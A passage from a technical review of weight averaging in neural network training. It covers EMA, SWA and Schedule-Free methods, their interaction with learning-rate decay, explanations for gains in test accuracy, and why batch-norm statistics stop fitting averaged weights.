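| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 150 | 148 | 101 | 91 |

The mean epochs at which the EMA's accuracy peaked all fall within the first three quarters of the run, although single runs peaked as late as epoch 162. Stopping after three quarters of the run skips the low learning rates that the online weights need to reach their best accuracy.

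Morales-Brotons and colleagues attribute the averaged model's decline at low learning rates to a loss of implicit regularisation. In their account, the noise of large steps keeps the network from fitting details of the training set that do not carry over to new images, and low rates remove this protection. Noise and lag alone do not explain the decline. Both shrink as the rate falls, so the average should approach the online weights as these improve.

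They tested the explanation on CIFAR-100 with about 40% of the training labels wrong, where overfitting is especially harmful. After the averaged model's best epoch, they either kept decaying the learning rate or held it constant. Accuracy fell only when the rate kept decaying, so the decay caused the decline, not the longer training. This is good evidence for the explanation when labels are noisy. With clean labels the decline is much smaller, and the same mechanism is plausible but less firmly established.

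The gain from averaging also depended on the shape of the schedule. When Morales-Brotons and colleagues divided the learning rate by 5 at epochs 60, 120 and 160, the averaged ResNet-18 only matched the final SGD model, and only towards the end of training. They suggest that a step schedule can skip the best rate for averaging. Here the rate dropped from 20% of its initial value to 4%, whereas averaging worked best near 15% in the cosine run. A smooth schedule passes through every rate, so choosing the stopping epoch also chooses the final learning rate.

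Averaging did not change the best initial learning rate. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the online and averaged weights both did best with an initial rate of 1.2, although the averaged weights did equally well at 0.8. The benefit of averaging therefore came from ending training at a higher rate.

### Can averaging replace decay?

Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested averaging on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms. The tasks include translation, speech recognition, image classification and medical scan reconstruction. They usually trained with NadamW, a variant of Adam, and cosine learning-rate decay. They compared weight EMAs with equal-weight averages over a rolling window of recent checkpoints.

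When added to a decay schedule, both kinds of average reached the benchmark's target scores in about 78% of the steps needed without averaging. Ajroldi and colleagues estimate that training all the tasks to their targets would take 540 GPU-hours with an EMA and 636 without, a saving of 15%. Partway through a long run, the averaged model performed about as well as a model from a separate run with a shorter decay schedule ending at that point.

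The advantage of averaging shrank by the end of training. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a speech recogniser with the learning rate kept constant, lowered to half its maximum or lowered to zero. Averaging improved the final model substantially in the first two cases, but when the rate went to zero, the averaged and online models performed almost equally. Combining averaging with decay worked best. Averaging without any decay gave worse results than a decay schedule on every task except the reconstruction of scans, where results varied widely between runs. On two other tasks, averaging without decay reached the target score, but later than the alternatives.

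These results only partly match the early peak in image classification. Both studies found that averaging helps little when the learning rate is near zero. But Ajroldi and colleagues also compared the best scores reached at any point in training, and found mostly small gains from averaging. The CIFAR networks were trained on the same 50,000 images 200 times, so they may have benefited more from stopping before the low-rate phase. Neither study isolates the effect of this repetition.

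*Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for averaging in language models. The study trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, using either a constant learning rate or one that falls as 1/√t. Neither schedule depends on when training ends. A weight EMA was evaluated at many points along a single run and compared with separate cosine runs, each tuned for its own length. The losses were similar over nearly the whole range, up to 32 times the usual compute-optimal amount of text for the smaller model and 16 times for the larger. Settings chosen at 4 times the compute-optimal amount still worked up to the longest runs, with a clear gap only at the shortest length.

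Meterez and colleagues used an averaging window that grew in proportion to the length of training so far. With a fixed α, the limit of 1−α on the noise in Li and Gu's analysis stays the same however long training lasts, but a growing window lowers it. This may explain why the earlier fixed-window experiments that Meterez and colleagues cite came close to the results of learning-rate decay but didn't match them.

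Their theory also indicates when a constant rate suffices. In linear regression, suppose the curvature of direction k falls as k^(−a) and that direction's share of the initial loss falls as k^(−b), with 1 < a < b ≤ 2a. If the final model is an equal-weight average over a fixed fraction of the run, the loss falls at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the learning rate is proportional to

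1/t^γ, with γ = 1 − a/b

For b = 2a this is the 1/√t rule, and as b approaches a the learning rate becomes constant. Between these cases, averaging removes the need to plan a decay around the end of the run, but lowering the rate somewhat still helps.

Tuning may explain part of the disagreement with Ajroldi and colleagues, who mostly kept optimiser settings that had worked well with a decay schedule. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, show that the best schedule changes when the finished model is an average. In their example, a single noisy step goes from w(0) to w(1) = w(0) − ηg. The mean of the two points is w(0) − (η/2)·g, which is where a step half as long would end. The best learning rate for the mean is therefore twice the best rate for the last point.

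In five repetitions on small language models, raising the final learning rate from 5% of its peak to 10% or 15% made the last online weights worse by 0.0009 and 0.0038 bits per byte of text, respectively. The same changes improved a model that mixed the last weights with an average of recent checkpoints. At the 5% setting, the average alone did worse than the last weights alone, but a mixture with 40% of the average improved the loss by 0.0008. These differences are small, but they imply that experiments can understate the benefit of averaging if they keep a learning-rate schedule tuned for the last weights.

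*SwaFlow* (2026) uses a growing window to average the weights of a 3-billion-parameter language model that generates text by gradually transforming noise. None of its training runs decayed the learning rate. The average was computed after training from saved checkpoints, with α(t) = 2^(−100/t), so a checkpoint's share halved over 1% of the training so far. The averaged weights had a loss of 0.968 on held-out text, compared with 1.006 for the online weights of the same run. This is a large gain from averaging at a constant learning rate, but it doesn't show whether decaying the rate would have gained more.

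### Decay and averaging together in an image generator

Large diffusion models usually train at a constant learning rate and generate images with an EMA of their weights. Hu and colleagues examined this practice using a diffusion transformer with 675 million parameters, trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. The standard run used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and an EMA with α = 0.9999. They started separate branches from five late checkpoints and lowered the learning rate in each branch to a hundredth of its value over 40,000 steps.

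The table below shows image quality as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The values come from 5,000 generated images and are means over three sets of random draws. Each decay result comes from the end of a separate branch. The last column shows Schedule-Free, a method that builds averaging into the optimiser.

| Steps at the end | Constant rate, online | Constant rate, EMA | Decay, online | Decay, EMA | Schedule-Free |
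|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 13.73 | 9.50 | 9.71 | 9.36 | 9.37 |
| 340,000 | 13.82 | 9.42 | 9.52 | 9.23 | 9.29 |
| 360,000 | 11.58 | 9.27 | 9.61 | 9.32 | 9.19 |
| 380,000 | 11.08 | 9.23 | 9.57 | 9.18 | 9.12 |
| 400,000 | 11.15 | 9.21 | 9.49 | 9.12 | 9.05 |

Either method alone removes most of the damage that noise does to the online weights, and here averaging removes slightly more than decay. Using both beats the standard recipe in four of five branches, but not in the one that ran from step 320,000 to step 360,000, so the gain depends on when decay begins. The gain is also small, at most 0.19. The three sets of draws repeat only the image generation, so a second training run might change the order of the closest results.

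The weights that fluctuated least did not always produce the best images. Hu and colleagues summed the variance of all weights over 20 successive checkpoints near step 400,000. The EMA had 0.08% of the variance of the online weights at the constant rate, Schedule-Free had 0.02%, and decay with an EMA had 0.0016%. But Schedule-Free had the best FID at that point. Over 5,000 more training steps, the loss fell slightly for Schedule-Free and the constant-rate EMA but not for the decayed run. The decayed run was then training at a hundredth of the standard rate, so some stagnation was to be expected.

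### Schedule-Free training

Schedule-Free feeds an average back into training, which does not help automatically. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried copying the averaged weights into the online network once per epoch, and the held-out accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.83% to 74.47%. They suggest that the average is a good point near the online weights but no advance towards a better region. Schedule-Free, which Aaron Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, never resets the optimiser's own weights. It changes the place where the optimiser measures the gradient:

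y(t) = (1−κ)·z(t) + κ·x(t)

z(t+1) = z(t) − η·g(y(t))

x(t+1) = (1 − 1/(t+1))·x(t) + (1/(t+1))·z(t+1)

The weights z take the full-sized steps, and their equal-weight average, x, is the final model. The method computes the gradient g at y, a point between z and x, and a constant κ sets how close y is to x. At κ = 0, the method is ordinary SGD with an average that does not affect training. At κ = 0.9, a jump in z moves y by only a tenth as much, so noise in z has less effect on the next step.

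Song and colleagues show that this raises the highest stable learning rate on a quadratic loss from 2/d, the limit for plain gradient descent, to 2/((1−κ)d), which is ten times as high when κ = 0.9.

They then tested whether Schedule-Free follows the river by training a language model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate, once with AdamW and once with Schedule-Free AdamW. From saved checkpoints, they ran a short decay phase with steps too small to move the weights far along the river. The loss of the AdamW model dropped sharply, which indicates that its weights had been high on the valley walls. The Schedule-Free model hardly improved, and adding a weight EMA did not help it either, so its averaged weights were apparently already near the valley floor.

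This result requires a well-chosen κ. The average x is also a weighted average of the gradient points y. After T steps, the share of step t is roughly proportional to (t/T)^(C−1), with C = 1/(1−κ). The last tenth of training makes up about 88% of the average at κ = 0.95, but 19% at κ = 0.5, where old weights make the average lag. A short decay phase did lower the loss in the experiments with κ at 0.1 and 0.5.

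Schedule-Free can also fall behind AdamW with cosine decay when batches are large. Song and colleagues corrected this by setting C separately from κ, which allowed a shorter memory without slowing the updates. The modified method matched the cosine run. In *AMUSE*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead raise κ during training, so that the gradient point starts near the fast weights and moves towards the average. They combined this with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across directions, and tested it on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Adding an EMA or a decay phase to constant-rate Muon improved it considerably, but it still did worse than their method.

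In Hu and colleagues' image-generation experiments, Schedule-Free had a lower FID than the constant-rate EMA at all five reported checkpoints, though learning-rate decay with an EMA was slightly better than Schedule-Free at the first two. After 800,000 steps, Schedule-Free's FID on 50,000 images was 1.874, compared with 2.077 for the constant-rate EMA, but this longer comparison did not include decay. Most of Schedule-Free's advantage in training loss came from an auxiliary term that aligns the model's internal features with those of another network. Its denoising error was only about 0.1% lower.

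Schedule-Free used four times the learning rate of the standard run. AdamW broke down at that rate after about 219,000 steps, so quadrupling the rate alone does not reproduce the gain. An intermediate rate might have narrowed the gap.

A benchmark of smaller models gave the opposite ranking. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) found that Schedule-Free reached a good loss on a set of face images but generated worse samples than its competitors. According to Hu and colleagues, Schedule-Free came last on the main measure in three of the benchmark's four tasks, and last among the stable runs in the fourth. The competing optimisers all had a late decay phase, during which they overtook Schedule-Free on one text task. The benchmark's models had 17 million to 137 million parameters, but they also differed from the 675-million-parameter transformer in architecture,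 data and training objective, so the reversal cannot be attributed to size alone.

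## Effects on test accuracy

The averaged model usually classifies new images more accurately than the finished online model. In the five comparisons that Morales-Brotons and colleagues made with correct labels, the gain was between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points. The gain is far larger when many training labels are wrong, but on some other datasets averaging has no effect on accuracy or reduces it. These differences help test four explanations of why averaging improves accuracy.

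### Gains on small images

The table compares SWA and the weight EMA, stopped at the epoch where its accuracy was best, with the online weights at the end of training. Part of the EMA's gain comes from recomputing its batch-norm statistics after training.

| Network and data | Online accuracy | EMA accuracy | SWA accuracy | Online loss | EMA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.63% | 78.55% | 78.69% | 1.02 | 0.84 |
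| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.82% | 73.64% | 73.28% | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.07% | 82.72% | 82.71% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 95.62% | 95.75% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 66.03% | 67.97% | 68.11% | 1.60 | 1.35 |

Each gain is larger than the standard deviation over three runs, which was always below 0.3 points. The EMA and SWA differ by at most 0.36 points, and neither is consistently better. The paper's appendix lists the EMA's loss on CIFAR-10 as 0.17 instead of 0.15.

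Averaging lowered the test loss by 14% to 36% but the error rate by only 3% to 9%. The loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class, so it can fall without any change in the predicted class. For example, raising that probability from 0.1% to 5% cuts the loss from 6.9 to 3.0, even if the predicted class is still wrong. Much of the reduction in loss probably comes from less extreme probabilities on images that the averaged model still gets wrong.

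Stopping at the epoch with the lowest held-out loss gave a less accurate model in all five cases. For VGG-16, whether averaging helped depended on the stopping criterion. The EMA with the lowest loss reached 72.3% accuracy, slightly below the online weights.

The EMA weights are more accurate than the online weights by a much larger margin early in training, when the learning rate is high and the online weights are noisy. Morales-Brotons and colleagues think this partly explains the success of EMA teachers in self-supervised learning. Earlier papers had mainly credited the steadiness of the teacher's predictions, but a more accurate teacher also gives the student better targets.

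### Wrong labels in the training set

CIFAR-100N contains the CIFAR-100 training images with labels from human annotators, and about 40% of the labels are wrong. Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on this set and tested it on correct labels. The online weights reached 55.5% accuracy and the EMA weights reached 65.15%. On CIFAR-10N, the ten-class equivalent, the EMA raised accuracy from 78.09% to 86.71%.

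On CIFAR-100N, the EMA model's test accuracy peaked at epoch 100 of 200, when the learning rate was still around 0.4, and then fell to 55.5%. By the end of training, both models had learned every wrong label in the training set.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues measured training accuracy separately on correctly labelled and mislabelled images to see when this happened. A network that has learned only general patterns tends to classify a mislabelled image correctly, so its prediction differs from the label. To match the wrong label, it usually has to memorise that image. At epoch 99, the EMA matched 90% of the right labels and 28.8% of the wrong ones. The online weights took until epoch 142 to fit the right labels about as well, and by then they matched 68.2% of the wrong ones.

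Stopping the online network early would not have given the same benefit on CIFAR-100N. Its accuracy on held-out images peaked around epoch 190, because at epoch 100 the large steps still made its weights too noisy.

On CIFAR-100N, the EMA also beat eight of the eleven methods designed for wrong labels that Morales-Brotons and colleagues list from a public leaderboard. The best of the eleven, DivideMix, reached 71.13%, but it trains two networks at once and uses their predictions to correct the labels.

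### Features for another dataset

A network's last layer predicts the class of an image from features, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Features that capture general properties of images should also be useful for classes the network has never seen. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested this by replacing the last layer of a trained ResNet-18, freezing the other layers, and training the new layer on a different dataset for 50 epochs. They did not average the new layer's weights, so any difference in accuracy comes from the frozen features.

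With features from Tiny-ImageNet, the new classifier reached 52.77% on CIFAR-100 using the online network, 57.30% using the EMA from the best-accuracy epoch and 57.78% using the EMA from the lowest-loss epoch. A ResNet-18 trained entirely on CIFAR-100 reached 77.63%. In three other pairings of datasets, the EMA improved accuracy by 1.9 to 4.5 points.

The gain on CIFAR-100 is more than twice the gain on Tiny-ImageNet itself. The EMA with the lowest loss was about 0.9 points less accurate on Tiny-ImageNet than the EMA with the best accuracy, but its features transferred slightly better. The last part of training may therefore improve a network's fit to the classes it was trained on while making its features somewhat less general.

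Averaging may not account for all of the gain, because the averaged networks also stopped 50 to 60 epochs earlier than the online network. The experiment did not include an online network from the same epochs, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from stopping early.

### Larger images and other datasets

*EMASAM* (Ratchatorn and Tanaka, 2026) compared a weight EMA with ordinary SGD and with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training towards regions where nearby weights also have low loss, but it takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

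The table shows mean accuracy over three runs on CIFAR-100 and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. PyramidNet-110 is a deep network whose layers gradually widen.

| Network | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, EMA | CIFAR-100, SAM | EMNIST, SGD | EMNIST, EMA | EMNIST, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.62% | 79.25% | 79.80% | 88.07% | 88.01% | 90.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.21% | 81.50% | 79.41% | 88.44% | 87.96% | 89.25% |
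| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.50% | 81.96% | 84.05% | 86.67% | 86.10% | 89.58% |
| PyramidNet-110 | 75.92% | 80.74% | 79.15% | 89.03% | 86.78% | 89.16% |

On CIFAR-100 the EMA improved test accuracy by between 0.5 and 4.8 points. The largest gains are surprising because the averaging window covered only about 6% of an epoch, with α at 0.99 and a batch size of 32. The EMA may also have steadied the batch-norm statistics, which are noisy when batches are small, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of averaging the weights. On EMNIST the EMA was less accurate than SGD with all four networks, though the difference was negligible with ResNet-18.

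Ratchatorn and Tanaka also trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ResNet-50, the EMA raised accuracy only from 76.45% to 76.51%, and the share of images with the right class among the model's top five guesses fell from 93.22% to 92.87%. With ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the EMA raised accuracy from 69.16% to 71.04%. A weak baseline may explain part of that rise. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet to about 77%, and averaging improved it only slightly.

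Izmailov and colleagues had reported a larger gain for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, from 76.15% to 76.97%. They took a finished network, trained it for 10 more epochs with a cyclical learning rate and averaged the checkpoints with SWA. But they compared the result with the original network, not with one that had 10 more epochs of ordinary training, so some of the gain may come from the longer training.

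Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaging matched or slightly improved the best score of a run with learning-rate decay across their seven tasks. Translation improved most clearly. On ad-click prediction, both kinds of average lowered the loss from 0.1237 to 0.1235.

### Language models and other generators

Averaging helps language models most when training has not lowered the learning rate. The 3-billion-parameter model in *SwaFlow*, trained at a constant rate after warm-up, scored an average of 41.8% on six multiple-choice tests with its online weights and 43.4% with its EMA. Random guessing would score 37.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two tests. Scores rose from 34.4% to 42.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 28.6% to 30.8% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The other four scores changed by 0.4 points or less.

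The advantage remained after both sets of weights were trained further on examples of instructions and answers. The model that started from the EMA then averaged 44.5%, and the other averaged 43.3%.

*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) tested averaging on a language model that learns to predict the words of a text in any order. EMAs with α values of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 all did better than no averaging, and the EMA with 0.9999 did best.

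Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular use, often involves small batches, which can make the quality of the generated text vary widely from step to step. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, found that a weight EMA smooths out these swings but often improves more slowly than the online model because of its lag. They corrected for the lag, and the corrected average improved faster and finished better than both the plain EMA and the online weights.

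Models trained with learning-rate decay are harder for averaging to outperform. Meterez and colleagues found that an EMA reached about the same loss as separately tuned cosine runs, so it replaced the decay without improving on it.

Averaging can again outperform learning-rate decay after the weights are quantised. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and compared a weighted average of checkpoints from a run at a constant learning rate with two decay schedules, storing each weight in 4, 3 or 2 bits after training. The average had a lower mean perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, than either decay schedule under both quantisation methods. Its advantage was largest at 2 bits.

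Some generators seem to depend on averaging much more heavily. *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (Rampal, Ward-Leikis et al., 2025) used diffusion models with an EMA of α = 0.999 to add local detail to coarse climate simulations of New Zealand. Runs without an EMA, or with α = 0.5, gave such poor results that the paper leaves them out of the comparison and gives no figures for them. An average with α = 0.5 has a window of only two updates, so it removes very little noise.

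### A more central point

The simplest explanation is that averaging moves the weights from the edge of a region of good solutions towards its middle. Izmailov and colleagues build on a result by Stephan Mandt and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that, under strong assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate produces weights that follow a bell-shaped distribution around the minimum.

In a space with many dimensions, almost no sample from such a distribution lies near the center. Suppose a network has a million weights, each fluctuating independently around its best value with standard deviation s. The current weights are then about 1,000s from the best point, and the distance rarely differs from that by more than 2s. SGD can run for a very long time without getting much closer, but the average of 100 independent samples is only about 100s away.

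Izmailov and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05 and averaged the weights of the checkpoints from epoch 140 onwards. The individual checkpoints were about 65% accurate, but the averaged network reached 81.7%. Conventional training with learning-rate decay gave 80.8% after 200 epochs.

Noise alone explains why the average beats its own checkpoints, but not why it can beat a network whose learning rate has fallen almost to zero, since that network's weights have also settled. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that such a network ends up near the edge of a broad region of low training loss. They plotted training loss and test error along the line between a conventionally trained ResNet-164 and its SWA counterpart, and the two curves had similar shapes but were offset. The conventional network had slightly lower training loss, but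 its test error was about 1.5 points higher. An offset like this can raise test error less near the middle of the region than near the edge.

### Restarting training from the average

Even if the averaged weights are better than the online weights, continuing training from them can reduce accuracy. When Morales-Brotons and colleagues copied the EMA into the online network once per epoch, the held-out accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.83% to 74.47%. The EMA of the restarted run was also worse during training than the EMA of an ordinary run.

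Noisy steps may soon carry the weights away from the average after each restart, which would erase the advantage. This fits the explanation that averaging finds a more central point in the same valley of the loss, and counts against the idea that it finds a different, better valley.

Lag is another possible reason for the failure. Training used 40,000 images in batches of 128, and the average was updated every 16 steps, or about 19.5 times per epoch. With α = 0.992, an average that starts at the online weights covers only about 8% of the distance they travel in an epoch if they move steadily in a straight line. Copying the average back into the online weights would undo the other 92%. Weights do not move in a straight line in real training, and α was lower at the start, but the restarts must still have slowed progress considerably. The slower progress may therefore have contributed as much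 to the loss of accuracy as the position of the average did.

### An approximate ensemble

An ensemble improves accuracy because its members make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel when their predictions are averaged. Izmailov and colleagues show that if the networks' weights are close together, a single network with the average of those weights gives nearly the same predictions as the ensemble.

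Let f(w) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to some class. Take n checkpoints w₁ to wₙ with average w̄, and write Δᵢ = wᵢ − w̄ for the distance of each checkpoint from the average. A Taylor expansion around w̄ gives

f(wᵢ) = f(w̄) + ∇f(w̄)·Δᵢ + terms of order Δ²

The ensemble's prediction is the mean of these values. The distances Δᵢ add up to zero by the definition of an average, so the first-order terms cancel:

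mean of f(wᵢ) = f(w̄) + terms of order Δ²

Two individual checkpoints still differ by a first-order amount, ∇f(w̄)·(Δᵢ − Δⱼ). When the distances are small, the averaged network is therefore much closer to the ensemble than the checkpoints are to each other. The argument also holds for a weight EMA if the ensemble gives each checkpoint the same share as the EMA does.

A model with one weight and f(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) shows how quickly the approximation gets worse with distance.

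| Two weights | Their predictions | Ensemble | Prediction of the averaged weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.7109 and 0.7503 | 0.7306 | 0.7311 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.5000 and 0.8808 | 0.6904 | 0.7311 |

When the weights are ten times as far apart, their predictions differ about ten times as much, but the approximation error is about 90 times as large.

Izmailov and colleagues checked the approximation on real networks by training ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 with a cyclical learning rate for 20 epochs. Successive checkpoints predicted the same class for at most 87.33% of test images, while the averaged network agreed with the ensemble on 95.26%. The average distance between predicted probabilities was 0.126 for successive checkpoints and 0.079 for the averaged network and the ensemble. The averaged network approximates the ensemble fairly well, but the second-order terms are clearly not negligible.

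With the same amount of training on CIFAR-100, SWA came close to the test accuracy of ensembles of 6 to 12 networks for ResNet-164 (79.77% against 79.84% for the ensemble) and VGG-16 (73.91% against 74.26%). The gap was larger for WideResNet-28-10 (81.46% against 82.27%).

The Taylor argument is least reliable when the checkpoints are far apart, as they probably were in the constant-rate run whose checkpoints had an accuracy of 65%. Averaging improved accuracy the most in that run, so the comparison with an ensemble cannot be the whole explanation. The small gains after full learning-rate decay fit both this explanation and the previous one, because once the weights barely move, the checkpoints make the same predictions and have no noise left to remove.

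### Flatter minima

Another common explanation is that averaging leads to flatter minima. If the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted by a distance δ, a minimum with curvature d has an extra test loss of ½dδ², so halving the curvature halves the extra loss.

Izmailov and colleagues compared an SWA network with a conventional one by moving the weights away from each in ten random directions. Training loss and test error both rose more slowly around the SWA network. Along the line through the two networks, the conventional network lay close to a steep rise in the loss, with the flat region on the side towards the SWA network.

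The main objection is that networks computing the same function can differ in flatness. Laurent Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 that none of the known definitions of sharpness can explain by itself why some networks generalise better. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight v and then by a weight u, and the right answer for an input of 1 is 1. The squared-error loss is (uv − 1)². Setting u = v = 1 or u = 0.1, v = 10 gives zero loss and the same output for every input, but the steepest curvature, 2(u² + v²), is 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second. Networks with rectified linear units, which replace negative activations with zero, allow the same rescaling between successive layers.

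The measurements of SWA could be correct despite this objection. The two networks had the same architecture, and their layers may have had similar scales. But the random steps had fixed lengths in raw weight space, so a difference in scale could account for part of the difference in width.

There is also evidence that flatness alone is not enough to improve test accuracy. Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues designed a training method that searches for wide minima. According to Izmailov and colleagues, it found wider minima than SGD but reached about the same accuracy.

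Ratchatorn and Tanaka's results give further reason to doubt that an EMA helps mainly by reaching flatter minima. On EMNIST, SAM, which searches for flat regions directly, improved on SGD with all four networks, while the EMA did not improve on SGD with any of them. If both methods helped mainly by reaching flatter minima, they should help on the same datasets. But Ratchatorn and Tanaka did not measure flatness, so the EMA might have failed to find flatter minima on EMNIST, or might have found them and lost accuracy for some other reason.

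### Continued noise as regularisation

Morales-Brotons and colleagues attribute the gain in test accuracy to the noise of large steps, which keeps a network from memorising its training images. Ordinary training loses this protection at the end, when the steps must shrink so that the online weights can settle. With averaging, training can stop while the steps are still large.

The experiments with wrong labels support this best. The averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an online model that fit the right labels similarly well, and its accuracy fell only if the learning rate kept decaying. The transfer results also support this, because the features from the earlier stopping epoch were usually slightly better.

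This explanation also accounts for much of the variation between tasks. Memorisation does the most harm when labels are wrong, and the gain from averaging was largest there. It does some harm when a network sees the same 50,000 images 200 times, and the gains there were moderate. Language models often see most of their training text only once, so they have less chance to memorise it. For them, averaging has mostly matched a well-tuned decay schedule. These tasks also differ in model, optimiser and loss, so the comparison is suggestive but not a controlled test.

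Ajroldi and colleagues varied the peak learning rate and found no special benefit from averaging at higher rates, which appears to conflict with this explanation. But all of those runs lowered the rate to zero, which removes the noise that the explanation depends on. A better test would vary the final learning rate on data with and without repetition.

Continued noise cannot work without one of the other mechanisms, because the online weights at a high learning rate are inaccurate until averaging moves them to a more central point. It also doesn't explain why the same averaging settings that raised PyramidNet-110's accuracy by 4.82 points on CIFAR-100 lowered it by 2.25 points on EMNIST.

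## Why batch-norm statistics stop fitting the averaged weights

A weight EMA can have good weights and still classify images badly, because its batch-norm layers normalize activations using means and variances computed with other weights. Ordinary training never runs a batch through the averaged network, so its statistics are still unmeasured when training ends, as Izmailov and colleagues noted for SWA. Substituting a moving average of the online network's statistics gives variances that are too large.

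### Why averaged variances are too large

Take one unit in the first layer, which computes the activation w·x from its weights w and the input x. Its input is the image itself, so the inputs have the same distribution at every checkpoint. Let m be their mean and Σ their covariance matrix (in this section Σ is a matrix, not a summation sign). Over the training images, the activation has

mean = w·m  and  variance = wᵀΣw

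The mean is linear in the weights, so averaging the means wᵢ·m of the checkpoints wᵢ gives exactly w̄·m, the mean of the model with the averaged weights w̄.

The variance is quadratic, so averaging works differently. Write each checkpoint as wᵢ = w̄ + Δᵢ and expand:

wᵢᵀΣwᵢ = w̄ᵀΣw̄ + 2·w̄ᵀΣΔᵢ + ΔᵢᵀΣΔᵢ

The deviations Δᵢ average to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over the checkpoints. The last term does not:

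average of stored variances = w̄ᵀΣw̄ + tr(Σ·Cov(w))

Cov(w) is the covariance of the weights within the averaging window, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the inputs are independent, the extra term is each input's variance times the variance of its weight, added over all inputs. The extra term can't be negative, so the stored variance of a first-layer unit is never too small, and it is too large whenever the weights have varied in a way that affects the activation.

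Suppose a unit has two independent inputs with variance 1, and its weights are (1, 0.5) at one checkpoint and (1, −0.5) at another. Its activation variance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 at both checkpoints, so the stored variance is also 1.25. But the averaged weights are (1, 0), which give a variance of 1. The difference of 0.25 is the variance of the second weight across the two checkpoints. The batch-norm layer therefore divides by √1.25 = 1.118 instead of 1, so the normalised activations have 0.894 of their proper scale.

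The formula assumes that the program averages the variances with the same coefficients as the weights. Copying the online network's latest statistics instead doesn't avoid the problem. If the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, the latest stored variance is still too large by the same amount on average, and the latest mean is also off because it reflects a single noisy setting of the weights.

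### Longer windows and larger steps

In the one-weight model, the expected variance of the weight within the window is V − V_avg, the fluctuation of the online weight minus that of the average. This difference is the noise that averaging removes from the weights but the stored variance still includes. A longer window removes more of this noise, so it also increases the error in the stored variance.

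Steady movement of the weights adds a second error. If a weight moves by v at every step, its variance within the window is v²·α/(1−α)². That is 9,900v² at α = 0.99 and 999,000v² at α = 0.999, so a window ten times as long makes this error about a hundred times as large. The error keeps growing with the window for as long as the weight travels in one direction, whereas the error from fluctuation can't exceed V. This is one reason to expect little harm from a moderate window and a lot of harm from a much longer one.

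Both errors shrink as the learning rate falls, because smaller steps make the weights fluctuate and move less. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, saw the same dependence in the running statistics of an ordinary online network, which lag behind its weights even though they cover only about ten batches. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches of 8,192 images and a correspondingly high learning rate. For saved checkpoints, they measured the mean activation of one randomly chosen channel on each of 100 batches. Early in training, the running mean often lay outside the range of those measurements. By the end, when the weights had converged, the running statistics usually gave as good a validation error as freshly measured ones, provided the batches were large enough. A weight EMA performs best well before the end of training, while the learning rate is still fairly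 high, so it doesn't benefit from this convergence.

### From one layer to a whole network

At evaluation, batch norm scales and shifts each channel by fixed numbers, so it doesn't correct for an input that has shrunk. If every layer in a plain chain has the same error as the unit above, the second layer receives a signal at 0.894 of its proper scale and shrinks it again, to 0.8. After ten layers the signal is at 0.894¹⁰, or about 0.33. Batch norm in training mode would have restored the scale at each layer, because it uses the variance of the activations it receives.

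Shrinking alone would not change any predicted class. If every final score falls to a third of its value, the highest score stays highest and the network only becomes less confident. The classification errors come from features of real networks that the plain chain lacks.

A bias is a number that a layer adds to its output whatever the image is, so it doesn't shrink along with the signal that enters the layer. Suppose the signal adds 2 points more to class A's score than to class B's, and the last layer's biases add 1 point more to B's than to A's, so A wins by 1 point. If the signal shrinks to 0.33 of its size, it gives A an advantage of only 0.66, and B wins by 0.34. Biases in earlier layers do shrink, but less than the signal. With a factor of 0.894 per layer, a bias added in the eighth layer is still at 0.8 of its size after the tenth.

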